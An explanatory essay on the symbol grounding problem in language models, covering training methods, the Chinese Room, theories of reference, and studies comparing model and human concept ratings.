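# Grounding in AI systems and the errors that come from lacking it

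## What does it mean for a model's concepts to be grounded?

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, grounding is the connection between a system's concepts and the things in the world they are about. A person learns the concept of heat from stoves, fevers and summer afternoons as well as from the word "hot". A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, encounters the word mostly alongside other words. Philosophers have argued since 1980 over whether a machine that only manipulates symbols can mean anything by them. The question now matters in practice because people take advice from language models and let them carry out tasks, and a weak connection between a model's concepts and the world might cause mistakes that are hard to notice in fluent prose.

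The word "grounding" covers several different connections, and a system can have much of one and little of another. Which connections a language model has, and how much of each, depends on how its developers made it.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it is first trained to predict text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the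 probability the network gave to the actual next token. In the sentence "Don't touch the pan, it's still hot", a network that gave "hot" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. Training usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). Over that much text, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

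Information about the pan's heat reaches the network only through sentences written by people who felt it or read about it. Training also corrects the network's predictions by comparing them with what the writer put next, so where most writers repeat a mistake, the network gets a lower penalty for repeating it too. Few current models learn from text alone. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists more than a billion images and more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

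A network fresh from this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1, which completed "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then ran on to the governor of Florida. Developers therefore train the network on sample requests with good answers, and after that on human judgments. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes reviewers who rate several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. In the common recipe a second network, the reward model, learns to predict such preferences. It gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to the formula

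P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is about 88%. The language model then goes through reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier version.

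At this stage, the model's contact with the world comes through the reviewers. A fact about how long cast iron stays hot gets into the training if a reviewer looks it up, but not if the reviewer goes by what sounds right. Aalto University's course *Large Language Models* includes a warning that preferred answers are not necessarily correct. According to Lambert, much of the feedback now comes from other AI models. Lambert also points out that this kind of training has no environment, so the model writes an answer and gets a score but never has to deal with the answer's consequences.

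Reinforcement learning on outcomes replaces the human reviewer with an automatic check. It works in checkable domains, where developers can test answers quickly and reliably, such as formal mathematics and much of programming. Software compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The score therefore depends on a test result rather than an opinion. This gives the model real contact with a small part of the world, though in the basic version it still gets only one score for each whole response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a shift in 2026 towards training over many steps with tools. A model can then edit a file, run it, read the error message and try again, so its own actions change the input it gets next. Human judgments are still part of training, and Lambert notes that models trained heavily on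 checkable rewards also get large amounts of preference training.

It is unclear how much the later stages of training change a model's concepts. Lambert thinks these stages mostly draw out what the network already learned from predicting text, but leaves open whether very long reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. If they mostly draw out existing knowledge, contact with outcomes changes how a model uses its concepts more than it changes the concepts themselves.

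### The Chinese Room

The philosophical dispute began with much simpler programs, which Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. If a customer in a story was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that the customer did not eat it. Some researchers took this to show that the program understood the story.

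Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, answered with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He follows the rules to choose which Chinese characters to hand out in response to others, identifying them purely by shape. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions about it, and the characters he hands out are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle reasons that if running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. The man runs it without understanding Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough.

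A common objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would still not know that a given character means hamburger. Another objection, which bears more directly on grounding, is that if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would acquire meaning from what the robot sees and does. Searle answered that the camera's signals would arrive in the room as more uninterpreted symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that even if a man in a robot's head is the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, it does not follow that every link would fail to give symbols meaning.

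Searle argued that computers lack the causal powers of the brain and so have no understanding, not even partial understanding. Someone who fully accepts this will find most later discussion of degrees of grounding irrelevant. Later researchers mostly studied a narrower question from his example, about how symbols connect to what they stand for.

### A dictionary with no way out

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named that puzzle in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asks how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the people who read them. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown words, and the search never reaches a word the learner understands. This is difficult but perhaps not hopeless for an adult learning a second language,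 since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar using their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning a first language from the dictionary alone. He adds in a footnote that all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary does, so the argument also applies to a machine that has read a whole library.

Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A learner forms iconic representations, which are internal copies of the shapes that objects project onto the sense organs, and these are enough to tell one horse from another. From them the learner extracts the features that reliably distinguish horses from other things, such as donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, "zebra" can get its meaning from a description, a horse with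 stripes, and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. Most words can therefore be learned from definitions alone, provided that the chain of definitions reaches words grounded in direct experience.

Harnad aimed the argument at programs that follow explicit rules, and hoped that neural networks would learn features from sensory input. Language models are neural networks, but they mostly receive tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the puzzle for language models, asking what makes any of a network's vectors about something outside language if the vectors record only how words relate to other words.

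### Kinds of grounding

This question is hard to answer partly because researchers use "grounding" to mean different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings, and the word "hot" can illustrate all of them.

Referential grounding is the link that makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing or property. For example, it links "hot" to high temperature itself, the physical property that a hot pan has.

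Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to perception or bodily action. For example, "hot" is connected to the sting on the fingertips and the hand jerking back. Under the definition Coelho Mollo and Millière use, the connection is between representations within the same system, so it doesn't explain how the feeling of a sting comes to be about heat.

Relational grounding consists of a word's connections to other words. For example, "hot" is the opposite of "cold" and stronger than "warm", and anything hot has a temperature. These connections include definitions, inferences, and statistics about which words occur together. Models learn a huge number of these statistics by predicting text.

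Communicative grounding happens between speakers. If a diner warns that the curry is hot, a friend might ask whether "hot" means temperature or spice. Once they have settled that, they can rely on the same sense of the word for the rest of the meal.

Epistemic grounding links language to a store of information. A program for restaurant kitchens might look up "hot" in a food-safety table to find the temperature at which soup must be kept. MYCIN, an early example from the 1970s, searched a collection of medical rules to suggest diagnoses for blood infections.

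Coelho Mollo and Millière regard referential grounding as the basic kind because the other four either connect representations with each other or assume that someone's words already mean something. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue that a language model can have referential grounding without images or a body, which others strongly dispute. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, thinks they have not solved the problem but agrees that referential grounding is the kind at issue. However, the kind that is basic for meaning need not matter most for good decisions. For example, a system could refer to heat without being able to predict how quickly a pan cools.

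Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment about an imaginary brain implant, the "sensorigraph", to argue that even the richest sensorimotor grounding does not guarantee reference. The implant records everything that millions of people perceive and do from birth onwards, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect "hot" with every burn and every spoonful of soup someone blew on, but it would still only predict recordings, much as a language model only predicts text. The two authors grant that the recordings hold far more information about the world's structure than text does, and they treat the difference as one of degree.

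The network in this story also never acts, so it lacks another kind of grounding, grounding through interaction, in which concepts are shaped by acting and seeing what happens. A cook who turns down the flame and watches the oil stop smoking learns the effect of their own choice. A network trained to predict recordings of cooks learns only what usually follows when cooks turn down the flame, which may also depend on their reasons for doing so. Robots and some language models are now trained through interaction.

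Companies that sell language models use "grounding" in a more modest sense, to mean attaching search results or a customer's documents to an answer. This is closest to epistemic grounding. It can make an answer more accurate and easier to check, but the attached material is more text, so it doesn't connect the model's concept of heat to heat itself.

### Consciousness, accuracy and capability

Grounding is easy to confuse with consciousness, partly because Searle's example leads readers to imagine sitting in the room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle was describing the argument's conclusion in terms of consciousness by 2010, a shift that the original argument does not directly support. Harnad allowed that a system with fully grounded symbols might still lack subjective meaning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post named after their paper, Coelho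 Mollo and Millière likewise hold that a system's states can be about things without the system having a mind.

Grounding is also distinct from accuracy. Someone who believes that a cold stove is hot must have a concept of heat that is about heat to make that mistake. A printed encyclopedia contains many true sentences but has no concepts.

It is harder to say how grounding relates to capability. The man in the Chinese Room gives perfect answers by stipulation, so the thought experiment gives no reason to expect mistakes from a system that lacks grounding. Harnad wrote that grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general, because if symbols alone produce the performance people want, it doesn't matter whether they have meaning of their own. But Harnad also suspected that ungrounded programs would keep failing in odd places, and described the sort of program that answers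 questions about a scene sensibly until it turns out to lack the fact that a telephone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves. That prediction was about programs built from hand-written rules. Language models, which learn from data, now pass law exams and handle the telephone case easily. Evidence that weak grounding causes errors in them would have to come from their behaviour, since the thought experiments alone can't establish it.

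### Four questions that people run together

Suppose a cook asks a language model what to do about a pan of smoking oil. Referential grounding concerns whether the model's word "hot" refers to the temperature of the oil. It is a separate question whether the model's concept of heat resembles a human one. The concept might group things by features useful for predicting text or earning rewards, and Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of such a system's states are partly or wholly "alien".

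Another consideration is the accuracy of the system's world model, which it uses internally to predict how its surroundings change, including in response to its actions. The test is whether the system can predict what happens when somebody throws water on hot oil. A physicist from another planet, with no skin and no word for pain, might predict this very well and still have a concept of heat quite unlike a cook's.

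The last question is whether the model represents its own situation accurately. It cannot see the pan unless somebody sends a picture. It may have no way to tell whether ten seconds or ten minutes have passed since the cook's last message, or whether the cook is real or part of a test. A model with an excellent grasp of physics could still advise waiting for the oil to cool when the curtains are already on fire.

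## Can a system trained on text refer to things in the world?

When a language model tells a cook to take smoking oil off the heat, the cook assumes that "oil" means the oil in the pan. A sceptic would say that the cook alone supplies this meaning, and that nothing in the model connects the word to oil.

The best-known version of this scepticism comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on paper, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. By meaning they mean a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument has three premises:

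1. A language model learns only from form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one of the things it relates.

If all three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning. A long list of telephone numbers with no names shows why someone might accept the last. A careful reader could learn from the list how many digits a number has and which digits tend to follow which, but not whose phone each number would ring.

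Bender and Koller count a speaker's intentions as part of meaning, so a system could lack meaning in their sense and still refer to things. Most philosophers who disagree with them defend only the more modest claim that a model can have referential grounding.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a thought experiment. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never come across the things the castaways talk about, but it is very good at statistics, and eventually it can predict how they will answer each other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. When a castaway mentions coconuts, the octopus sends back the kind of signal that has usually followed such signals. Intuitively,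 the reply is about coconuts only to the castaway who reads it.

In the original story, Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways might never notice the switch. The comparison is a little unfair to Bender and Koller, since the octopus had only two people's conversation to learn from, while a language model is trained on text about coconuts, levers and medieval sieges. Still, nobody can now cite failure at catapult questions as evidence that models lack meaning. The argument is left with an intuition about an octopus that never slips up, and the octopus's messages could neither confirm nor refute that intuition.

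Harnad, who argued that definitions help only a learner who has already grounded some words directly, remains sceptical. Harnad holds that direct grounding requires robotic capacity, the ability to pick out and interact with the things words name. On this view, a model trained on text has only descriptions written by people whose words were grounded.

### Words with a history

People wrote the text that language models are trained on while talking about actual things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that this history may be enough to make a model's words refer to the same things. Their argument challenges the premise that a model learns only from form, which seems safe because the model receives text as strings of tokens.

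Mandelkern and Linzen draw on a theory of reference from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this theory, someone gives a name to a person or thing, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Later speakers refer to the original bearer because their use of the name descends from that beginning, however little they know about the bearer. For example, many people's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic that bear his name. Kripke noted that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, so these people have a false belief about Peano rather than a true one about Dedekind. If ants happened to trace "Peano" in the sand, the marks would refer to nobody. A model's use of "Peano", by contrast, descends from text by people who were talking about him.

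In Kripke's theory, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Otherwise, someone who liked the name "Napoleon" and gave it to a pet aardvark would still be talking about the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model can form such an intention, which makes the theory hard to apply here.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey several ways around this. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that the model's design can replace the intention, at least for proper names and for words like "gold" that name natural kinds. Developers build the model to continue the patterns in its training text, which keeps its use of "Napoleon" in line with past use. On Koch's account, the intention was needed only to secure that continuity. Jessica Pepp drops the intention requirement altogether. Pepp cites children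 and cases in which people refer to something involuntarily, and concludes that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who otherwise think that a model's output inherits its meaning from human text, raise a harder case. A model can draw a picture with keyboard characters and introduce a new name for one part of it. No human has used that name for that part, so the model has no earlier use to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald reply that if ascribing intentions to the model is the most workable way to explain its behaviour, it has the intentions it needs. Pepp suggests that the model might instead have a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind. Both replies credit the model with more than a chain of past uses, which the inheritance view had treated as enough.

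The historical account is convincing about words, but it makes reference very easy to achieve. The name "Peano" in a book's index also refers to Peano, even though the index has no understanding of him. Rhee (2026) similarly objects in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a chain of use explains how a word stays connected to a thing, but not how that connection guides what the model does.

### Does meaning need anything outside language?

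Some critics reject the premise that meaning relates form to something outside language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill observe that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful even though neither has a clear referent. They think such words get their meaning from how they relate to other concepts. Text contains plenty of evidence about those relations, so a model trained only on text could learn them.

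Reto Gubelmann goes further and argues that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to language models. Gubelmann says the problem arose from a theory of the mind as a machine that manipulates inner symbols, and that it extends to ordinary language only if one accepts a doubtful theory of meaning. If meaning lies in the norms for using words, there is no gap to bridge between symbols and things.

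These arguments work better for some words than for others. Much of what people know about justice consists of its relations to fairness, law and punishment. But a cook who asks about oil wants to know about the stuff in the pan, and we still need to explain what connects the model's answer to that stuff. Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed one version of the theory, held that concepts must mediate between the senses and behaviour. A text-only model doesn't have senses or behaviour in any straightforward way.

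### Two conditions for being about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask when a network's internal state is about something. They set two conditions. The information condition requires the state to carry information about the thing. The selection condition requires that evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information.

A state carries information about something when cause and effect make the two vary together, as smoke varies with fire. Carrying information can't be enough for reference, because every effect carries information about its causes and most effects don't represent anything. An account based only on information also can't explain mistakes. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a brain state that flies usually set off and bees sometimes do. If the state is about whatever sets it off, then it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog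 isn't mistaken when a bee sets it off.

The selection condition explains why the frog is mistaken when it responds to a bee. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist today because past hearts pumped blood, so their function is pumping, not thumping. Similarly, if natural selection kept the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, then the state's function is to detect flies, and responding to a bee is an error. Learning within a single lifetime can also give a state a function.

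One can fairly easily argue that language models meet the information condition, because events shape what people write, and the writing shapes the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that even the arrangement of words reflects the arrangement of things. For example, the verbs in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" come in the order in which he came, saw and conquered. This weakens the premise that nobody can learn a relation from only one side. The list of telephone numbers has dialling codes, so even without knowing who anyone on it is, a reader could work out that certain people probably live in the same town.

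These links between a model and the world are indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think and talk about it. Harnad could answer that those people have directly grounded many other words, such as "metal" and "heavy", and that their concept of uranium rests on these. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on people's contact with the world is a substantial difference, but they don't think it rules out reference. Their disagreement with Harnad is about whether a system can refer to things when all its links to the world are indirect, which the uranium example doesn't settle.

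### How training for accuracy could select a state

The selection condition is harder to meet, because text prediction rewards a network for matching what writers wrote next, whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is that developers later train the model to meet standards that involve the world, such as factual accuracy.

Suppose developers ask a model the boiling point of water on the summit of Everest. The right answer is about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is low, but text about boiling water mentions 100 °C far more often. Say the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and "100 °C" a probability of 0.6. A judge who considers only accuracy prefers the right answer.

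Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how a method called direct preference optimisation would use this judgment. The developers do without a separate reward model. They adjust the language model so that the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The penalty for the pair of answers is

−ln σ(β[ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)]).

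p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model gives the right and wrong answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the frozen copy gives them. As before, σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. At the start the model and the copy agree, so both logarithms are zero and the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the right answer to 0.6 and lowers the wrong one to 0.2, the penalty with β = 1 falls to −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

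Training lowers the penalty by changing how the network's internal activity affects its answers. Suppose some of this activity varies with the air pressure of the place being discussed, while other activity only links "water boils" to "100". Giving the pressure-related activity more influence makes the right answers about Everest, La Paz and pressure cookers more probable, so training will tend to increase that influence. After many such questions, the pressure-related activity affects the model's answers partly because it carries information about air pressure. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, it now has the function of carrying that information. If it signals sea-level pressure when the question is about Everest, it misrepresents the pressure there.

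This shows how a state could come to refer, but Coelho Mollo and Millière call their case a toy example, and it isn't an observation of a particular network. The judge's beliefs about air pressure may also be wrong, so it is unclear whether the activity has the function of tracking air pressure or of tracking what judges believe about it. This is much like the problem of the frog, flies and bees. The case is clearer in domains where outputs can be checked. Whether a program passes its tests, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim reference only for domains in which this kind of training emphasised accuracy.

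The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has meaning, since models are already impressive before it begins. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters. Many simple organisms have internal states that are about something, and a system could produce impressive output without any such states. The reply answers Grindrod, but it also means that people can infer very little about how capable a model is from the fact that it can refer to things.

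Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction can be enough for reference without fine-tuning. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best evidence comes from a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and developed internal states that track the pieces on the board. But Othello has a few fixed rules and a small board, and they expect prediction alone to produce reference only in limited domains.

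### Borrowed grounding

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. A model produces useful answers because people have already grounded the text it learned from, and people then interpret what it writes.

They set this out by comparing two routes from a person's situation, h, to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, a well-informed person consults reliable material and interprets it, which supports a set of claims P_human(h). On the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model produces text, and the person interprets the text as a set of claims P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

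P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that the human route supports every claim in the answer. A hallucination is a claim in the answer that the human route doesn't support. For example, a model might correctly say that water boils at about 70 °C on Everest and add that a climber first measured this in 1953. If no source supports the addition, it is a hallucination, even if by luck it is true. A falsehood that the human route supports, because the reliable sources contain it, doesn't count as one.

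Floridi and colleagues also give a strict standard for ambiguous prompts. If people in different situations could send the same prompt, a fully safe answer includes only the claims that the human route supports in all of those situations. For example, two cooks might ask how long their pan will take to cool, one with a cast iron pan and the other with a thin aluminium one. The model receives the same words from both, so it should either ask what the pan is made of or say only what is true of both pans.

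The definitions are useful, but they don't fully support the conclusions of Floridi and colleagues that language models have no unmediated access to the world and that hallucinations are intrinsic to this architecture. Their diagram has an arrow for direct experience of the world only on the human side, so the lack of access is an assumption of the framework. A model that runs its own code and reads the error message doesn't fit the diagram well. The definition of a hallucination also doesn't indicate how often hallucinations should occur.

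Floridi and colleagues agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model is linked to the world through people. They disagree about whether such a link can belong to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that dependence on other people affects only how a state came to be about uranium, not whether it is about uranium. Floridi and colleagues regard the model's apparent competence with meaning as derived from human experience and practice.

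Rhee, a physicist, takes a middle position. Rhee thinks the common philosophical description of a word "hooking onto" a thing wrongly suggests a single link between one word and one object. People cannot inspect a speaker's mind for such a link. They judge that the speaker is referring to Paris because the speaker can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepts corrections and keeps to the topic. Rhee attributes this ability to a "referential profile", a structured collection of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social habits. A person's profile for Paris may include the smell of the metro. A model acquires only what has left traces in language, and training converts those traces into numerical relations spread across the network. Rhee calls the result "derivative reference" and sees the discovery of network features that respond to particular entities as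 indirect evidence for it.

Profiles make it easier to see how reference could be a matter of degree. No living person has met Napoleon, so a model might have most of what a historian has for "Napoleon", apart from the feelings and the visits to battlefields. It would have much less of what a cook has for "hot". But if competent use of words shows that a speaker refers to things, then an octopus that never makes a mistake seems to refer to coconuts. This is easier to reconcile with Rhee's account than with Bender and Koller's, as long as the reference is derivative.

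### The thermostat

Much simpler devices also test the selection account. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms and switches the heating off. The bend carries information about the temperature, and engineers chose the strip for that reason. The strip can even be wrong, since sunlight falling on it can make it bend and switch the heating off while the room is still cold. By the two conditions, the bend seems to refer to the temperature of the room.

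Readers raised versions of this objection under Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, and neither philosopher replied there. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more causal complexity changes nothing in principle. That doesn't count against Coelho Mollo and Millière, who say explicitly that a system can refer without understanding anything. Wojciech Kryszak's example is harder to dismiss. Kryszak asked about PID controllers, devices that hold things like the temperature of a furnace at a target. A PID controller measures the gap e between the target and the actual temperature, and sets the heating power to

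u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt.

The three terms respond to the present gap, to the running total of past gaps, and to how fast the gap is changing. A technician adjusts the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ until the furnace holds its temperature. When it does, the gap is zero and isn't changing, so the running total supplies all of the heating power, which must equal the rate at which the furnace loses heat. The running total is therefore an internal state that carries information about heat loss, and engineers include it because it compensates for that loss.

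One could exclude the controller by saying that its states get their functions from the engineers' purposes and so have no meaning of their own. But people also choose the standards by which they fine-tune a language model, so this would exclude the model too. One could instead count only functions that a system acquires by learning, but some controllers adjust their own constants and would presumably qualify.

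The best response is probably to accept that the thermostat's strip refers to temperature in a minimal sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that very simple organisms have states with meaning, and that designers' choices can give functions to the parts of an artefact. This preserves their account, but it means that even very simple devices can refer. A language model can relate temperature to windows, weather and the price of gas, whereas a thermostat cannot combine its one state with anything else to infer that somebody has left a window open. Such connections make up most of the difference between the two, and they are part of Rhee's profiles but not of the two conditions.

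### Being wrong about something

A belief or statement can be wrong about something only if it refers to that thing. A person who thinks a cold stove is hot is still thinking about the stove. Similarly, a model that says water boils at 100 °C on Everest is wrong about water only if its answer is about water, so its hallucinations are not evidence that its words lack reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about internal states, which can have the function of tracking something and still track it badly.

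Once researchers have a theory of what an internal state ought to track, they can look for the source of a particular mistake. Millière and Buckner explain how this would work when a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's activity to detect whether the network has represented the subject as singular or plural. If the probe indicates plural, they shift the activity towards singular without changing anything else. If the model then chooses the right verb, they have evidence that the error came from a false representation of the subject and not from a later step. The probe alone cannot show that the state's function is to track singular and plural, so Millière and Buckner still need a theory like the selection account.

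Even if a model's states refer to things in the world, that does not make its answers more reliable. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network that, by coincidence, has the same parameters as a trained model. On their account, the trained model's states refer to things and the untrained network's states do not, because no training selected them. Yet both networks would compute the same probabilities for every possible answer to a question about smoking oil. Whether a cook should follow the advice depends on what the parameters encode about oil, heat and water, which is the same in both networks.

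## Which parts of human concepts do language models learn from text?

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words, for example on how pleasant their meanings are or how strongly people experience the things they name through smell. Giving a model the same questionnaires is one way to find out what its parameters encode about heat or oil. Where the model's ratings match people's, it has probably learned that part of the human concept.

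### Feelings, senses and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 English words, using human ratings from two public collections. The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, cover features such as pleasantness, emotional arousal and size. The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, cover six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and actions with five parts of the body. For "flower", raters would score how exciting it is, how much people experience it by smelling, and how much by moving the torso.

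The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0. Questions about the senses produced replies that the models had no body. The researchers therefore changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience", so the test measured what the models had learned about human experience.

GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness had a correlation of 0.93 with the human average, where 1 means the two rank the words identically and 0 means they are unrelated. For hand and arm actions, the correlation was 0.66. Xu, Peng and colleagues also tested whether each model differed from individual people more than people differ from each other. They found no evidence of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow features, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. The six comparisons on the senses and movement that showed no such evidence all involved GPT-4.

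The low scores on movement have at least two possible explanations. People may write less about how they move than about what they see, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise the related question of how much sensory experience language already conveys. If writers have captured much of a flower's smell in words, a model can learn a lot about smell from text alone.

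The GPT ratings date from May and June 2023, and newer models do much better on the sensory ones.

### Listing what comes to mind

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see what they bring up unprompted. It repeated an experiment in which people had listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 296 abstract nouns. The models did the same for 293 of the nouns, ten times each.

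The instructions give "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example answer for "sympathy". These words illustrate the four categories the researchers sorted every answer into. A hug is sensorimotor, friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is a verbal association. A language model did most of the sorting, and the results barely changed when two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand.

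About 32% of people's answers were internal states and 26% were verbal associations, compared with about 14% and 45% of GPT-5.4's answers. The other two leading models had a similar imbalance toward verbal associations. All three models gave roughly as many sensorimotor answers as people did, but often for different words.

To measure this, Chlapanis and colleagues took each category in turn and correlated how often people and a model used it across all 293 nouns. They then averaged the four correlations:

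mean r = (r_sensorimotor + r_internal + r_social + r_verbal) / 4.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.344, 0.464, 0.424 and 0.267, for a mean of about 0.37. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. The researchers estimate that two groups of people doing the task would reach about 0.97. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

The figure of 0.97 is for groups, and one person's list would match a group average less well. A single model sampled ten times might be more like one person than ten, but when Chlapanis and colleagues pooled the answers of all 21 models, the correlation rose only to 0.39. Translating the original German nouns into English could also lower the models' scores, but a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, makes this an unlikely explanation. Its human data came with English instructions,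 and the best model still reached only 0.37, against a human figure of 0.92.

Changing the instructions helped a little. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when the prompt asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of. But asking models to recall moments when they had personally encountered the thing made all three leading models less like people. Later training also seems to contribute to the gap. A version of Qwen3 8B trained only to predict text scored 0.45, while the finished version scored 0.36 with the same prompt, although the examples in that prompt may have influenced its answers.

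Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract concepts, because models did better on concrete words. However, the gap on concrete words was also large: the best model score was 0.53, against 0.92 for people.

### Rating on request

The same 21 models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them for ratings instead of lists of properties. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 features by scoring statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion" from 1 to 7. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 for humans. Larger models tended to give better ratings, but they did not tend to be better at listing properties.

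| | Listing properties | Rating on request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| People (estimated) | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Gemma's score for rating more than doubled between the smallest and largest versions, while its score for listing fell.

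The two tasks used different words, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared them on the 93 words and three categories common to both. Averaged over all the models, scores reached 78% of the human figure for rating and 32% for listing. The researchers infer that the models have learned how abstract words relate to feelings, senses and other people, but don't use this information the way people do when answering freely.

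This seems right, within limits. A model asked whether bereavement involves anger will probably answer well, but it might not have mentioned anger unprompted. Some evidence from inside the models also supports this. In two Gemma models, the researchers found internal features whose activity as the model began a list tracked people's ratings, in some cases better than the model's own ratings did. Artificially strengthening a feature associated with social content made one model list more social properties. The researchers treat this evidence as exploratory.

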